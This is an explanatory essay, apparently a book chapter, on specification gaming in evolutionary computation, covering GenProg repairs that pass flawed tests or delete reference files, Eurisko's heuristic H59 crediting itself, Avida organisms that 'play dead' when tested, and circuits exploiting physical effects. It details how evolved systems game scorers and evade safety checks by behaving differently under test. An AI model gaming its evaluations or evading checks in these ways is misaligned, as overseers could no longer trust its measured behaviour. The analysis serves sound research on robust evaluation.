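The function compares each number with the next one and returns "true" unless it finds a pair in the wrong order. An empty list has no pairs, so it passes. The missing check is whether the output contains the numbers that went in:

```python
from collections import Counter

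def sorted_copy(original, output):
    return in_order(output) and Counter(output) == Counter(original)
```

Counter records how many times each number occurs. For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, only the output 1, 1, 2, 3 passes. Weaker checks leave other loopholes. The output 0, 0, 0, 0 passes a test that only compares lengths, and 1, 2, 3 passes one that ignores repetitions.

Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program passes any test that only looks for a forbidden phrase in the output, because it prints nothing. Trying a few useless programs takes very little time and would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test before the search began.

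The software that ran the tests for the programming language PHP and the GenProg code around it interpreted results differently, and GenProg evolved programs that always crashed but passed the tests. Weimer blames a misunderstanding over bit shifting. The standard Unix convention shows how this can happen. When a process ends, the system reports a number equal to 256 times the program's exit code plus the number of any signal that killed it. An exit code of 0 means success. A program that finishes and reports failure with code 1 gives 256, while one killed by an illegal memory access, signal 11, gives 11. If the evaluator divides by 256 and drops the remainder, it gets 1 for the reported failure and 0 for the crash, so it counts the crash as a success. Checking for a signal first would prevent this error.

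### How one deletion changed everybody's score

Even the stricter sorting test depends on the evaluator having its own copy of the input. If the candidate program can write to the file holding the original list, it can empty that file and print nothing, and the input and output counts will match.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in another GenProg experiment. The correct outputs were in text files, and the fitness function rewarded programs whose output differed little from them. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though they were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted all the text files when it ran, and the test function then gave perfect scores to that program and its peers.

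In Weimer's slightly different version, the program deleted a single file of trusted output and printed nothing itself. The difference matters because if the evaluator had treated a missing file as empty, only programs that printed nothing would have passed, and most peers would still have failed. For every peer to score perfectly, the evaluator had to count a failed comparison as one that found no differences. Ordinary scripts can easily have this fault. For example, a script might measure error by counting the lines printed by the Unix tool diff, which shows where two files differ. If one file is missing, diff prints only an error message, to a separate stream, so the script records an error of zero. In both versions, the evaluator had no check that stopped it when its reference file was missing.

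Lehman and colleagues cite the paper by Schulte and colleagues for this episode, but that paper doesn't mention the deletion. All three of its authors contributed to Lehman's collection, so the story is probably first-hand, though without published measurements.

The deletion had such a wide effect because the candidates shared evaluator state, meaning anything that one evaluation can change and a later one depends on. Schulte and colleagues used populations of 40 and tournaments of three. Suppose that, with these settings, the candidates run one after another and the tenth deletes the files. The first nine keep their accurate scores, and the other 31, including the one that deleted the files, get perfect scores. Suppose also that one of the first nine is a partial repair and the best program in the population. If all the scores were accurate, it would win about 2.9 of the next 40 tournaments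 on average. After the deletion, each of the 31 wins about 1.3 on average, however bad it is, while the partial repair wins about 0.14, because it can win only when all three contestants come from the first nine.

In the following generation, if nobody restores the files, every candidate scores perfectly and tournament selection becomes random. (GenProg normally stops when a variant passes every test, so the run might instead end and report a false repair.) The program that deleted the files has no advantage over the 30 that ran after it, and its offspring need not inherit the code that deletes files. An ordinary exploit takes several generations to spread because it does so by leaving more copies of itself. Here 31 perfect scores appear in one generation, which fits the suddenness that Lehman and colleagues describe.

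This also makes the fault hard to trace. An experimenter who opens one of the 31 top programs at random has a 1 in 31 chance of picking the one that made the deletion, and the code of the other 30 contains no clue. Rerunning the original faulty program would be more informative. GenProg already runs a "sanity check" to confirm that the original compiles, passes the ordinary tests and fails the bug tests. If the experimenter repeated this check after the deletion, the original would pass its bug test, which could only mean that the evaluator is broken.

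Schulte and colleagues call the evaluation of each variant independent, but the test rig has to ensure that independence, and not every rig does. They left out two programs, atris and flex, because the rigs and tests for them didn't sufficiently isolate badly behaved variants. They also ran all evaluations in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. That protects the real computer, but not a target file inside the same virtual machine as the candidates. Each candidate needs a fresh copy of whatever it can alter, and the comparison should use files that no candidate can reach.

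Shared state can lower scores too. Weimer found tests in large open-source projects that compare files' modification times with fixed values. A candidate that rewrote one of those files could make every later candidate fail. Another test passes only before 31 December 2012, so a program that had passed it would fail from that day on, even without any tampering.

### Programs that slept

In one project, GenProg's evaluator limited the processor time each candidate program could use, to stop programs that never finish. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A program stuck in a loop keeps the processor busy and soon reaches the limit. But the operating system suspends a sleeping program, which then uses almost no processor time and can stay below the limit indefinitely.

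The missing check was a limit on elapsed time. Schulte and colleagues used an eight-second timeout, adopted after mutated code caused the standard build tools to stall. Some of their variants also ignored the usual termination signals, so the evaluator must be able to kill processes by force. The time limit also needs to cover compilation. Weimer points out that some language interpreters take part in their own compilation. A faulty variant of such an interpreter can loop forever during the build, before any test starts, which his team had not expected.

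It is less clear that sleeping was an exploit, because it may not have raised a program's score. If the evaluator waits for a program that never ends, the program gets no score and the search hangs. Selection would favour sleepers only if the evaluator gave some credit for staying within the limit, and neither account says it did. Weimer lists the sleepers with other programs that caused trouble on the host machine. Some killed the shell that had started them. Some sent developers so much email that Amazon, whose cloud computers the team was using, warned that it looked like spam. Others kept claiming memory until Linux, which kills processes when memory runs out, sometimes killed GenProg. A variant that kills GenProg leaves no offspring, so these were probably accidents of random mutation. They show what an evolved program can do to its host, but the empty list and the deleted files are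 better evidence of what selection rewards.

### A winning move that crashed the opponent

In a contest between programs, the opponents are part of the evaluator, so a program can win by crashing them. Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997 that ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most students wrote conventional search programs. Lehman and colleagues describe one entry that used an evolved neural network, with exponential output units that let it choose from a very wide range of coordinates. It won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

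A rough calculation suggests that a small change inside the network was enough to exhaust an opponent's memory. If the opponent stores the board as a full square grid with one byte per position, a move 8,000 squares away in both directions requires 64 million bytes, a lot for a computer of 1997, and a move a million squares away requires a million million. A unit that outputs eˣ gives about 8,100 when x is 9 and about 1.2 million when x is 14, so raising x by 5 covers that whole range. An opponent that listed only the occupied squares would have needed just one more entry for either move.

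On an infinite board a distant square is as legal as any other, so the player broke no rule of the game, although Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent". It exploited the tournament's practice of scoring a crash as a defeat, which is reasonable if reliable software is part of the assignment but misleading if the aim is to compare skill at tic-tac-toe. If the organisers had limited the coordinates, or replayed crashed games with a repaired opponent, the opening move would have been a wasted turn. The sources cited with this anecdote concern the earlier method for evolving Othello players, so the account of the tournament itself seems to rest on recollection.

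### Eurisko's credit-taking rule

In the oldest case here, a program altered its record of which rules deserved credit. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began planning Eurisko in 1976 as a program to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko varied and selected its heuristics, but it was not a standard evolutionary algorithm, because the heuristics themselves guided the changes, including changes to other heuristics. Each heuristic had a Worth between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been, and Eurisko chose heuristics with higher Worth when other considerations were equal.

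Eurisko had to record where its ideas came from so that it could assign credit. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the slot for a concept's creator at first always held Lenat's name, but the names of heuristics gradually took its place as Eurisko built new concepts.

In his 1983 account of the program *EURISKO*, Lenat reports that one of the first heuristics it synthesised, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues were excited but could not see what was good about it. After monitoring it carefully, they found that whenever a rule made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

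Later retellings change the details. According to a wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the heuristic listed itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, which caused Eurisko to use it more often. In Lenat's account, it added its name to the discoverers of conjectures, and nothing suggests that it removed the real discoverers. Lenat doesn't mention more frequent use, though that would follow from the preference for high Worth. The wiki entry also places the episode in Eurisko's preparation for a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller, whereas Lenat describes it as part of Eurisko's separate work on heuristics.

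Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code because Lenat wanted the program to be able to improve itself. An ordinary safeguard would not have worked, since a heuristic could rewrite any check he added. He found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent, and finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Lenat doesn't say exactly what the protected code contained. If it covered only the calculation of Worth and not the list of discoverers, H59 could have kept adding its name to the list and being rewarded for it. GenProg's target files raise the same problem. The data that a scoring program reads has to be protected along with the program itself, because otherwise a candidate can still delete it.

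Another synthesised heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It was itself machine-made, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko eliminated. Lenat attributes this to luck. If Eurisko had eliminated the others first, this one rule could have wiped out much of what the program had learned.

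## Organisms that evade safeguards and penalties

Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to "play dead" after he added a rule to Avida that removed mutants that replicated too fast. He wanted to keep replication speed constant while he studied how the organisms cope with high mutation rates.

Organisms in a population under heavy mutation can gain by copying themselves faster or by becoming more robust, so that fewer mutations do harm. Claus Wilke explains in an article from Caltech that organisms can trade speed for robustness. Suppose genotype A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as genotype B, but 80% of A's mutations are harmful and only 30% of B's. With an average of 0.1 mutations per copy, about 92% of A's copies and 97% of B's escape harm, so A produces 1.38 unharmed copies for every 0.97 of B's. With an average of two mutations per copy, only 20% of A's copies escape harm but 55%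 of B's do, so B produces 0.55 unharmed copies for every 0.30 of A's. Ofria wanted to study gains in robustness without interference from gains in speed.

Avida organisms can replicate faster by performing logic tasks that earn processor time. Lehman and colleagues describe how Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation, run the mutant alone in a test environment and measure its replication rate. The system removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," Ofria told Discover (2005). Replication rates stayed level at first but later started to rise.

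### A test with the same inputs every time

The organisms received random numbers to work on in the normal environment, but Ofria had left the inputs in the test environment the same every time, so an organism could use them to identify the test. An Avida organism can compare two numbers and run different code depending on the result. A mutant could therefore do the tasks in the normal environment and behave differently when it received the test's numbers.

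The two accounts differ on what the organisms did while being tested. In Discover's version, the organisms stopped processing numbers, which would have left them copying themselves at the basic speed. Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms stopped replicating. Both versions come from Ofria, who co-authored the later one, and neither includes the evolved code.

Organisms that stopped replicating in the test and organisms that only skipped the tasks would both have passed, because the rule removed only mutants that replicated faster than their parents. Ignoring a mutant that doesn't replicate normally makes sense, since it will leave no descendants. The two behaviours would need different fixes. Ofria could have caught the organisms that stopped replicating by looking for any that failed to replicate in the test and then divided in the population. That check would have missed the organisms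 that only skipped the tasks, because they would have looked like ordinary slow replicators.

Even crude recognition of the test could have given an organism an advantage. Avida stores numbers as 32 binary digits. An organism that checks only one digit will react to the test, but also to about half of the random numbers it meets in normal life. Checking three digits would cut that to one in eight. If the one-digit organism reacts by not replicating, it gains only if the tasks more than double its speed. If it reacts by skipping the tasks, it gains at once, because it copies itself at the old speed half the time and faster the other half. Discover's version, in which organisms skip the tasks, is therefore easier to explain as a first step.

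The safeguard also helped the evaders by removing their competitors. Suppose that among a million mutants, 1,000 replicate faster everywhere and one replicates faster only outside the test. The 1,000 would probably outcompete the single evader, but the safeguard removes them, so the evader becomes the fastest replicator in the population.

Its descendants can pass more easily if the parent's rate also comes from the test environment. A child that inherits the recognition code and picks up another useful task will show the same low rate under test as its parent, so it passes. A child whose recognition code breaks will do the tasks under test, appear faster than its parent and be removed, so the safeguard would help preserve the recognition code. Lehman and colleagues don't say where the parent's figure came from, so this is an inference from the rule, but it would explain why the rates kept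 rising after the first evasion.

### Random inputs and partial evasion

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs that organisms met in normal life, so they could no longer use the inputs to recognize a test. According to Lehman and colleagues, this helped, but replication rates still rose.

The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An Avida program does not need a special instruction for this, because its inputs are already random. If it performs a task only when the first input is even, it will do so about half the time. Such an organism has a 50% chance of passing a single test, and if it passes, it can then replicate faster in the population.

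A toy model shows when this pays. It is an illustration and not a description of Ofria's system. Suppose the system tests every newborn once and removes it if it does the task, which it does with probability p. In normal life it also does the task with probability p, and the task multiplies its replication by s. A newborn survives with probability 1 − p, and a survivor's average replication is 1 + p(s − 1), measured against an organism that never does the task. Relative growth is therefore

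G = (1 − p)(1 + p(s − 1))

An organism that always does the task has p = 1 and G = 0, because the test removes every one of its offspring. One that never does it has G = 1. To find the best value in between, set the derivative of G with respect to p to zero:

(s − 2) − 2p(s − 1) = 0

p = (s − 2) / (2(s − 1))

This is positive only if s is greater than 2. If the task at most doubles the replication rate, partial evasion loses more offspring than it gains, so a single random test is enough to prevent it. With s = 4, the best p is 1/3. Two thirds of the newborns survive, the survivors replicate twice as fast on average, and G is 4/3. At that rate, evaders would grow from one in 1,000 of the population to half of it in about 24 generations.

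Testing each newborn several times makes evasion harder. If the system runs k independent tests and removes any newborn that does the task in any of them, survival falls to (1 − p)^k. The best p becomes (s − 1 − k)/((k + 1)(s − 1)), which falls with each extra test and reaches zero when k = s − 1. The table gives the best p and the resulting growth for two values of s.

| Tests per newborn | Best p, s = 4 | Growth, s = 4 | Best p, s = 10 | Growth, s = 10 |
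|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Repeated testing can work, but the number of tests has to grow with the reward for evading them. Until there are enough tests, each extra one favours organisms that do the task less often, which are harder to catch in any later inspection.

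The model leaves out a feature of the real experiment that probably made evasion easier. Ofria's system tested only mutants, so exact copies of an organism that had passed were not tested. If a share m of newborns are mutants, growth becomes (1 − mp)(1 + p(s − 1)). With s = 4 and m = 0.1, growth rises with p up to p = 1. An organism that always does the task could not pass its first test, but one with p = 0.9 would pass one time in ten, and most of its descendants would then escape testing. With m = 0.9, the best p is 0.39, close to the toy model's 0.33. Since Ofria was studying high mutation rates, a large share of the newborns in his experiment may well have been mutants.

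His system also compared each mutant with its parent, whereas the model removes every newborn that does the task. If the parent's recorded rate already included the benefit of a task, a child that did the same task would be no faster than its parent and would pass. One lucky result could therefore raise the rate against which a whole line of descendants was compared.

### Measuring replication in the population itself

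Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

The earlier versions of the check used behaviour in one setting to predict behaviour in another. An organism could benefit from any difference between the two, whether it came from fixed inputs or from luck in a small sample. The new check measured replication in the population, which Ofria wanted to hold constant. An organism can now keep its measured rate low only by replicating slowly, as the check requires.

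In the toy model, the new check would remove an organism in any life in which it did the task. Only lives without the task leave offspring, so growth is 1 − p, which falls as p rises, however large s is. Doing the task at random no longer helps, because the organism cannot collect the reward when it is not being measured.

Comparing an organism with its earlier ancestors also prevents slow drift. If each generation could be 1% faster than its parent without being removed, perhaps because of measurement error, the population could be 2.7 times as fast after 100 generations. A comparison with an ancestor from the start of the experiment would reveal the increase long before then.

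Avida was unusually well suited to such a check. The software can record every organism's ancestry, and it changes an organism's speed only at division, so it could in principle calculate the new rate before the organism had benefited from it. Lehman and colleagues call the fix successful but don't report how level the rates stayed or how long Ofria ran the population afterwards.

Experimenters sometimes block a behaviour by taking away the means to carry it out, but this can also fail. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm that evolved many ways to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, researchers disabled the gripper so that the robot could not command it to open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box about clumsily. Instead, the arm evolved movements that struck the box with the gripper at just the right angle to force the fingers open, after which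 they held the box firmly.

### Costly genes that shared their code

A penalty can fail even when it applies in full to every organism. This happened in Aevol, a system whose digital organisms have genomes modelled on those of bacteria. In *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013) used Aevol to study organisms that secrete a public good, a substance that helps every organism it reaches. Each organism loses fitness for what it secretes, while the substance spreads to its neighbours. A mutant that stops secreting avoids this loss and still benefits from what the others produce.

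The team first evolved organisms that secreted a lot. To do this, they temporarily counted secretion as part of metabolism, the set of traits that an organism needs to live and reproduce, so that selection directly favoured secretion. (Lehman and colleagues, retelling the experiment, say instead that the researchers lowered the penalty for secretion.) The team then penalised secretion and let populations descended from 50 of these organisms evolve further.

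Secretion fell sharply in every case, as one would expect. Some ancestors repeatedly produced populations that lost it entirely, while others repeatedly produced populations that kept a low level. The arrangement of the secretion genes in the genome predicted the outcome, but the amount an ancestor had secreted did not.

Some secretion genes overlapped metabolic genes. An Aevol genome is a double strand of zeros and ones, and the software reads a gene three digits at a time. The digits 0110100 give the triplets 011 and 010 when reading starts at the first digit, but 110 and 100 when it starts at the second, so the same stretch can encode two different proteins. If a mutation changes the third digit to 0, the first triplet changes in both readings. Others shared an operon with a metabolic gene. The two genes in such an operon had the same start and stop signals, so damage to the start signal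 could shut down both.

Suppose a secretion gene is 60 digits long and shares 45 of them with a metabolic gene. Losing secretion raises fitness by 5%, and damaging the metabolic gene lowers it by 20%. A mutation in the 15 unshared digits that stops secretion gives its carrier an advantage and can spread. A mutation in the shared digits that damages both genes leaves its carrier about 15% less fit, and selection removes it. If every mutation in the shared digits did this, the overlap would cut the supply of successful non-secretors to a quarter.

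Frénoy and colleagues checked this mechanism by making many mutants from each ancestor. They counted the mutations that reduced secretion without reducing metabolic fitness, giving more weight to those that reduced secretion most. Ancestors with fewer such mutations retained more secretion. The secretion genes that survived the higher cost were also much more likely than the original ones to overlap a metabolic gene or share an operon with one.

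Those results could mean only that the protected genes happened to be there already. The team ran a second experiment, starting from organisms that did not secrete and never selecting for secretion directly. When secretion carried a high fitness penalty, the genes for it ended up more closely linked to metabolic genes than metabolic genes were to one another. There was no such difference when the penalty was low. This is good evidence that the arrangement of genes can itself evolve in response to the penalty. Biologists call this second-order selection, because it acts on the kinds of mutants that a lineage tends to produce.

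Lehman and colleagues head their account "Costly Genes Hiding from Natural Selection", which is slightly misleading because the penalty for secretion lowered fitness all along. Selection could not act on it effectively because so few mutants had lost secretion and kept a working metabolism. Ofria's organisms, by contrast, avoided a measurement. Raising the penalty in Aevol might still work if losing secretion came to raise fitness more than the damage to metabolism lowered it, but the surviving organisms would then have a damaged metabolism.

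dos Santos (2018) doubts that such links can preserve cooperation for good. In mathematical models and simulations of individuals, cooperation was stable only if further evolution could not break the link. Otherwise, selection favoured mutants that kept the private benefit and stopped cooperating. dos Santos also suggests that cause and effect may run the other way, with cooperation favouring the links. Frénoy's second experiment fits that suggestion, since the links there evolved along with costly cooperation.

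The two findings are compatible because most secretion in Aevol disappeared, and the overlaps protected only the remainder. A lineage could in principle break an overlap by duplicating the shared stretch, losing the secretion gene from one copy while keeping its metabolic gene, and then deleting the other copy. That takes several mutations, and the early ones may bring no benefit. The overlaps could therefore delay the loss for thousands of generations without making it impossible.

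Biologists have since used the mechanism deliberately. *Engineering gene overlaps to sustain genetic constructs in vivo* (Decrulle, Frénoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that places an essential gene inside a gene that engineers want to protect. It found a suitable design for 80% of the genes of the bacterium *E. coli*. When the team tested such a pair in the laboratory, a significant fraction of the mutations that affected the protected gene also harmed the essential one.

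### Adapting to the search procedure

*Second order selection pressures promoting the evolution and maintenance of cooperation*, a thesis on the Aevol work, calls the overlaps "evolvability suppression" because they reduce the ways a lineage can change. Bloat, the growth of evolved programs through useless code, has a similar effect. The pressure toward bloat comes from the search procedure itself, particularly from how it creates children.

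Junk code can protect a program's children from harmful mutations, even if it doesn't help the program do its task. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions, each child differs from its parent by one randomly chosen instruction, and 90% of changes to working code do serious damage. Only 10% of the children escape serious damage. If the program also has 180 junk instructions, 90% of the changes land in the junk, and 91% of the children escape serious damage, about nine times as many as before.

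Junk instructions protect a program's working instructions from mutation only if the number of changes per child stays the same as the program grows. If every instruction has its own fixed chance of changing, 20 working instructions are at the same risk however much junk surrounds them. Copying errors in Avida work this way, and extra instructions also take time to copy, so junk slows copying without giving the same protection. With the same fitness function, an experimenter could get long or short programs depending on how the mutation step was written.

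Bloat hurts the search in two ways. Long programs take more time and memory to run, until the whole process becomes extremely slow. The second effect, which Lehman and colleagues consider more fundamental, is that junk code absorbs helpful changes as well as harmful ones. In the example above, the search would need ten times as many children to try the same number of changes to working code.

Some experimenters have let evolution set its own mutation rate, which was generally expected to improve the results. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution turned mutation off entirely. This is less surprising given that selection acts immediately on the losses from harmful mutations, while improvements may come too late. Suppose one lineage mutates 10% of its children and half of those mutations are fatal, while another lineage never mutates. The first loses 5% of its children in every generation.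 If the two start at equal size, the second will outnumber the first by about 13 to 1 after 50 generations, unless one of the first lineage's rare improvements has spread by then.

The fitness function may score every program correctly in both cases, so neither is an exploit of it. Experimenters rely on mutation as Ofria relied on his test, although mutation isn't a safeguard, and lineages do better if they reduce the effect that either has on them. The robustness that Ofria set out to study is another of these adaptations. He was trying to isolate one response to the mutation procedure when his organisms evolved another response, this one to the test he ran after each mutation.

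### Is this deception?

Ofria told Discover, "If it was a test environment, they said, 'Let's play dead.'" Lehman and colleagues likewise compare the test to a predator. Researchers often talk this way, and there is a reasonable case for taking the word "deception" seriously for the organisms that reacted to fixed inputs.

Biologists call some traits deceptive without implying intention. A harmless fly's wasp-like stripes deceive birds because they make birds avoid the fly, and striped flies left more offspring for that reason. Playing dead in Avida meets a similar standard. The behaviour spread because it produced a false measurement that kept the organism alive. Without the safeguard, it would have been useless or harmful. It differs from an ordinary measurement error, such as the one Ofria and Wilke found with limited resources, because no organism evolved to cause that error.

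The case against calling this deception is that the word usually implies a plan to make someone else believe something false. Lehman and colleagues themselves say that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity". Selection can produce the behaviour without any such plan or belief, as it can with programs that "cheat". No organism changed its behaviour to save itself. Those that sped up under test died, while those that happened to contain a suitable comparison survived.

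The word also fits the later cases less well. After Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms did the task with the same probability under test as in normal life, but a single test was too small a sample to show what they usually did. In Aevol there was no false measurement, and bloat does not mislead anyone about how well a program works.

"Deception" is therefore defensible for the organisms that reacted to fixed inputs, provided it means only that selection favoured a behaviour because it misled a test. "Evasion" is safer for the other cases. The choice of word can affect what happens next in an experiment, because an experimenter who thinks of the organisms as deceivers may try to find and remove the deceptive code, and new variants can then evolve to do the same thing. Ofria stopped the organisms by changing where and how often he measured their replication, which didn't require finding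 that code.

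## Information leaking from the test apparatus

Ofria's organisms could recognise their test because its input numbers never changed. Answers can also leak through the order of trials, file loading times, or electrical noise in the room. Such information is a cue, meaning that an observer uses it although nothing evolved to send it.

The evaluator counts only right answers, so selection does not distinguish between an accidental cue and the evidence a candidate is supposed to use. Suppose a task has two equally likely answers, so that guessing scores 50%, and an accidental cue in the set-up matches the right answer 55% of the time. If offspring are proportional to score, the ratio of candidates that follow the cue to those that guess grows by 10% per generation. The followers go from one in 1,000 of the population to half of it in a little over 70 generations. A perfect cue does more damage,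 because once candidates score 100% by following it, learning the real task cannot raise their score.

### Food and poison in turn

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) studied this problem by evolving small networks that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Eight inputs showed which food item was present, four for summer and four for winter. Two more inputs fired after a meal, one as a reward for nutritious food and the other as a punishment for poison. A single output determined whether the network ate the item.

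In each season, two of the four items were nutritious and two were poisonous. The team randomly reassigned which were which for every lifetime, so that networks could not evolve with the answers built in. A lifetime covered three summers and three winters. Each season lasted five days and each item appeared once a day, for a total of 120 decisions per lifetime.

The published design shuffles the items each day, but Lehman and colleagues report that food and poison always alternated in what was evidently an earlier version. Networks with almost no connections or internal neurons then scored highly while ignoring most of their sensory input. They treated each item as the opposite of the last, so they ate every other one.

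The rule needs only two states, "just rewarded" and "not just rewarded". Write x(t) = 1 if item t is food and 0 if it is poison, and a(t) = 1 if the network eats it and 0 if not. A reward arrives only when the network eats food, so the reward is r(t) = a(t)·x(t). The rule is

a(t+1) = 1 − r(t)

The network eats the first item because it has received no reward yet. If the item is food, the network gets a reward and skips the next item, which is poison because the two strictly alternate. Skipping the poison brings no reward, so the network eats the next item, which is food, and it keeps choosing correctly from then on. If the first item is poison, the network eats it, gets no reward, eats the food that follows, and makes no more mistakes.

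Now suppose a coin toss decides each item. The rule's action depends only on earlier items, which carry no information about the next one. The network eats with some probability p and is right half the time whether it eats or ignores the item, so its accuracy is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2.

A network could carry out this rule with an output that is positive by default and one strong negative connection from the reward input, which would explain why the successful networks were so sparse. The rule can also outscore real learning. With the published numbers, a learner that tries every unfamiliar item eats four poisonous ones, two in each season, even if it never forgets. The alternating rule makes at most one mistake in 120 decisions. One of the published treatments also selected for fewer connections, which would have favoured the rule even more.

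Lehman and colleagues report that randomising the order solved the problem. Shuffling within a day still leaves a trace of the old pattern, because after one food item has appeared, one food item and two poisonous ones remain. Averaged over all possible orders, the reversal rule would be right about 54% of the time under the published design. That is far too low to compete with a network that learns, but only drawing each item independently would reduce it to exactly 50%.

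### A circuit with no clock

Candidates that run on physical hardware are exposed to heat, stray charge and radio waves as well as the evaluator's data. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted evolution to use such physical effects freely. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire.

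Thompson used a corner of the chip measuring 10 by 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and where its outputs went. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock or external components, but he allowed neither. Many people thought the task impossible. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a thousandth of a second.

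Thompson took care over what the evaluator might give away. He reset the chip before each candidate, to remove any conditions left by the previous one, and then played five half-second bursts of each tone in an order that changed every time. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each burst, and the score was

F = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10

where S₁ and S₁₀ are the summed readings for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. If the constants k₁ and k₂ were equal, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would earn a small score, because the integrator did not read the two waves quite alike. The search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson closed the loophole by setting the constants, which differ by less than 1%, so that copying scored zero.

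The population contained 50 circuits. By generation 2,800 the best one had only a rapid flicker on one tone, and by 3,500 it looked perfect in a photograph of the oscilloscope screen. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to about generation 5,000, the figure Lehman and colleagues give for the solution. At five seconds per evaluation, the experiment took two to three weeks.

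To find out which parts mattered, Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output. These paths included about half of the cells and wires. He then fixed the outputs of cells at constant values, one after another, and released a cell if fixing it lowered the score. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one in the top-left corner added stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing one at the bottom right badly damaged performance, although no neighbouring cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

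The circuit also depended on temperature, because its only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly over the whole range the chip's case had been exposed to during evolution, about 31°C, give or take five degrees. Thompson then heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a cold evening. In each case the output for one of the tones was wrong for a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues overstate this dependence when they write that the circuit worked only at the specific temperatures in the laboratory.

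The evidence that the circuit depended on one particular chip is indirect. Thompson moved the final population to a different region of the same chip rather than to a second chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7% of its score, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit had clearly adapted to its original region, and a different chip could well have caused a larger loss. Thompson proposed evaluating every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that designs could not depend on a single set of conditions.

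This circuit's behaviour depended on an unintended channel between unconnected cells. The circuit was not an exploit, though, because Thompson had asked for a solution that used the physics of the chip in any way that worked.

### An oscillator that picked up radio

Paul Layzell wanted ten transistors to produce a steady 25 kHz oscillation without any capacitors, the usual timing components. He tested candidates on a board of programmable switches that could connect the transistors in any combination. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the fitness function:

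F = a + k·(f_min/f_max)·(f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. If f was 60 Hz or lower, the candidate scored only a. For example, a signal that averages 24 kHz and ranges from 23 to 25 kHz earns 88% of the maximum for frequency.

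Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation had failed. Layzell therefore also rewarded output strength, even if the output was noise, so amplifiers scored points. He set the 60 Hz limit to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz, but he did not foresee the other sources of oscillation in the room.

Some circuits scored well even though an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts, with a rapidly changing frequency, instead of a stable oscillation. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough over two milliseconds for the test to count them as an oscillation. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and led to an open switch, whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms suited such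 a faint input.

Bird and Layzell's explanation is convincing but incomplete. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate responded when someone's hand came near, which supports the account of the very high resistance. However, they do not report the most direct check, which would be to switch off the computers and see whether the signal vanished.

In the search for an oscillator, ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, with a signal of at least 100 millivolts. Krakovna's public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, omits these successes and describes a search that was meant to produce an oscillator but made a radio instead.

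Even real oscillators sometimes depended on nearby laboratory equipment. A few stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Layzell loaded such a circuit again, it ran with the iron on or off, but only if the software set the switches in the original order, presumably because that order left a particular charge behind. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped when he disconnected the oscilloscope he was using to monitor them. The oscilloscope had been giving them a path to zero volts, and a simulated version of the circuit worked once he added a resistor to replace it.

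Bird and Layzell regard the radio mainly as a discovery. They argue that a simulation cannot produce a truly new sense organ because it contains only the interactions its programmer writes into it, whereas real components respond to many influences that nobody listed. The argument holds for physical influences such as radio waves, which ordinary circuit simulators leave out. But software can also leak information in ways its designers did not plan. The alternating food was entirely simulated, and its designers had written the order of the items themselves without noticing what it revealed.

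### The image classifier and the hard disk

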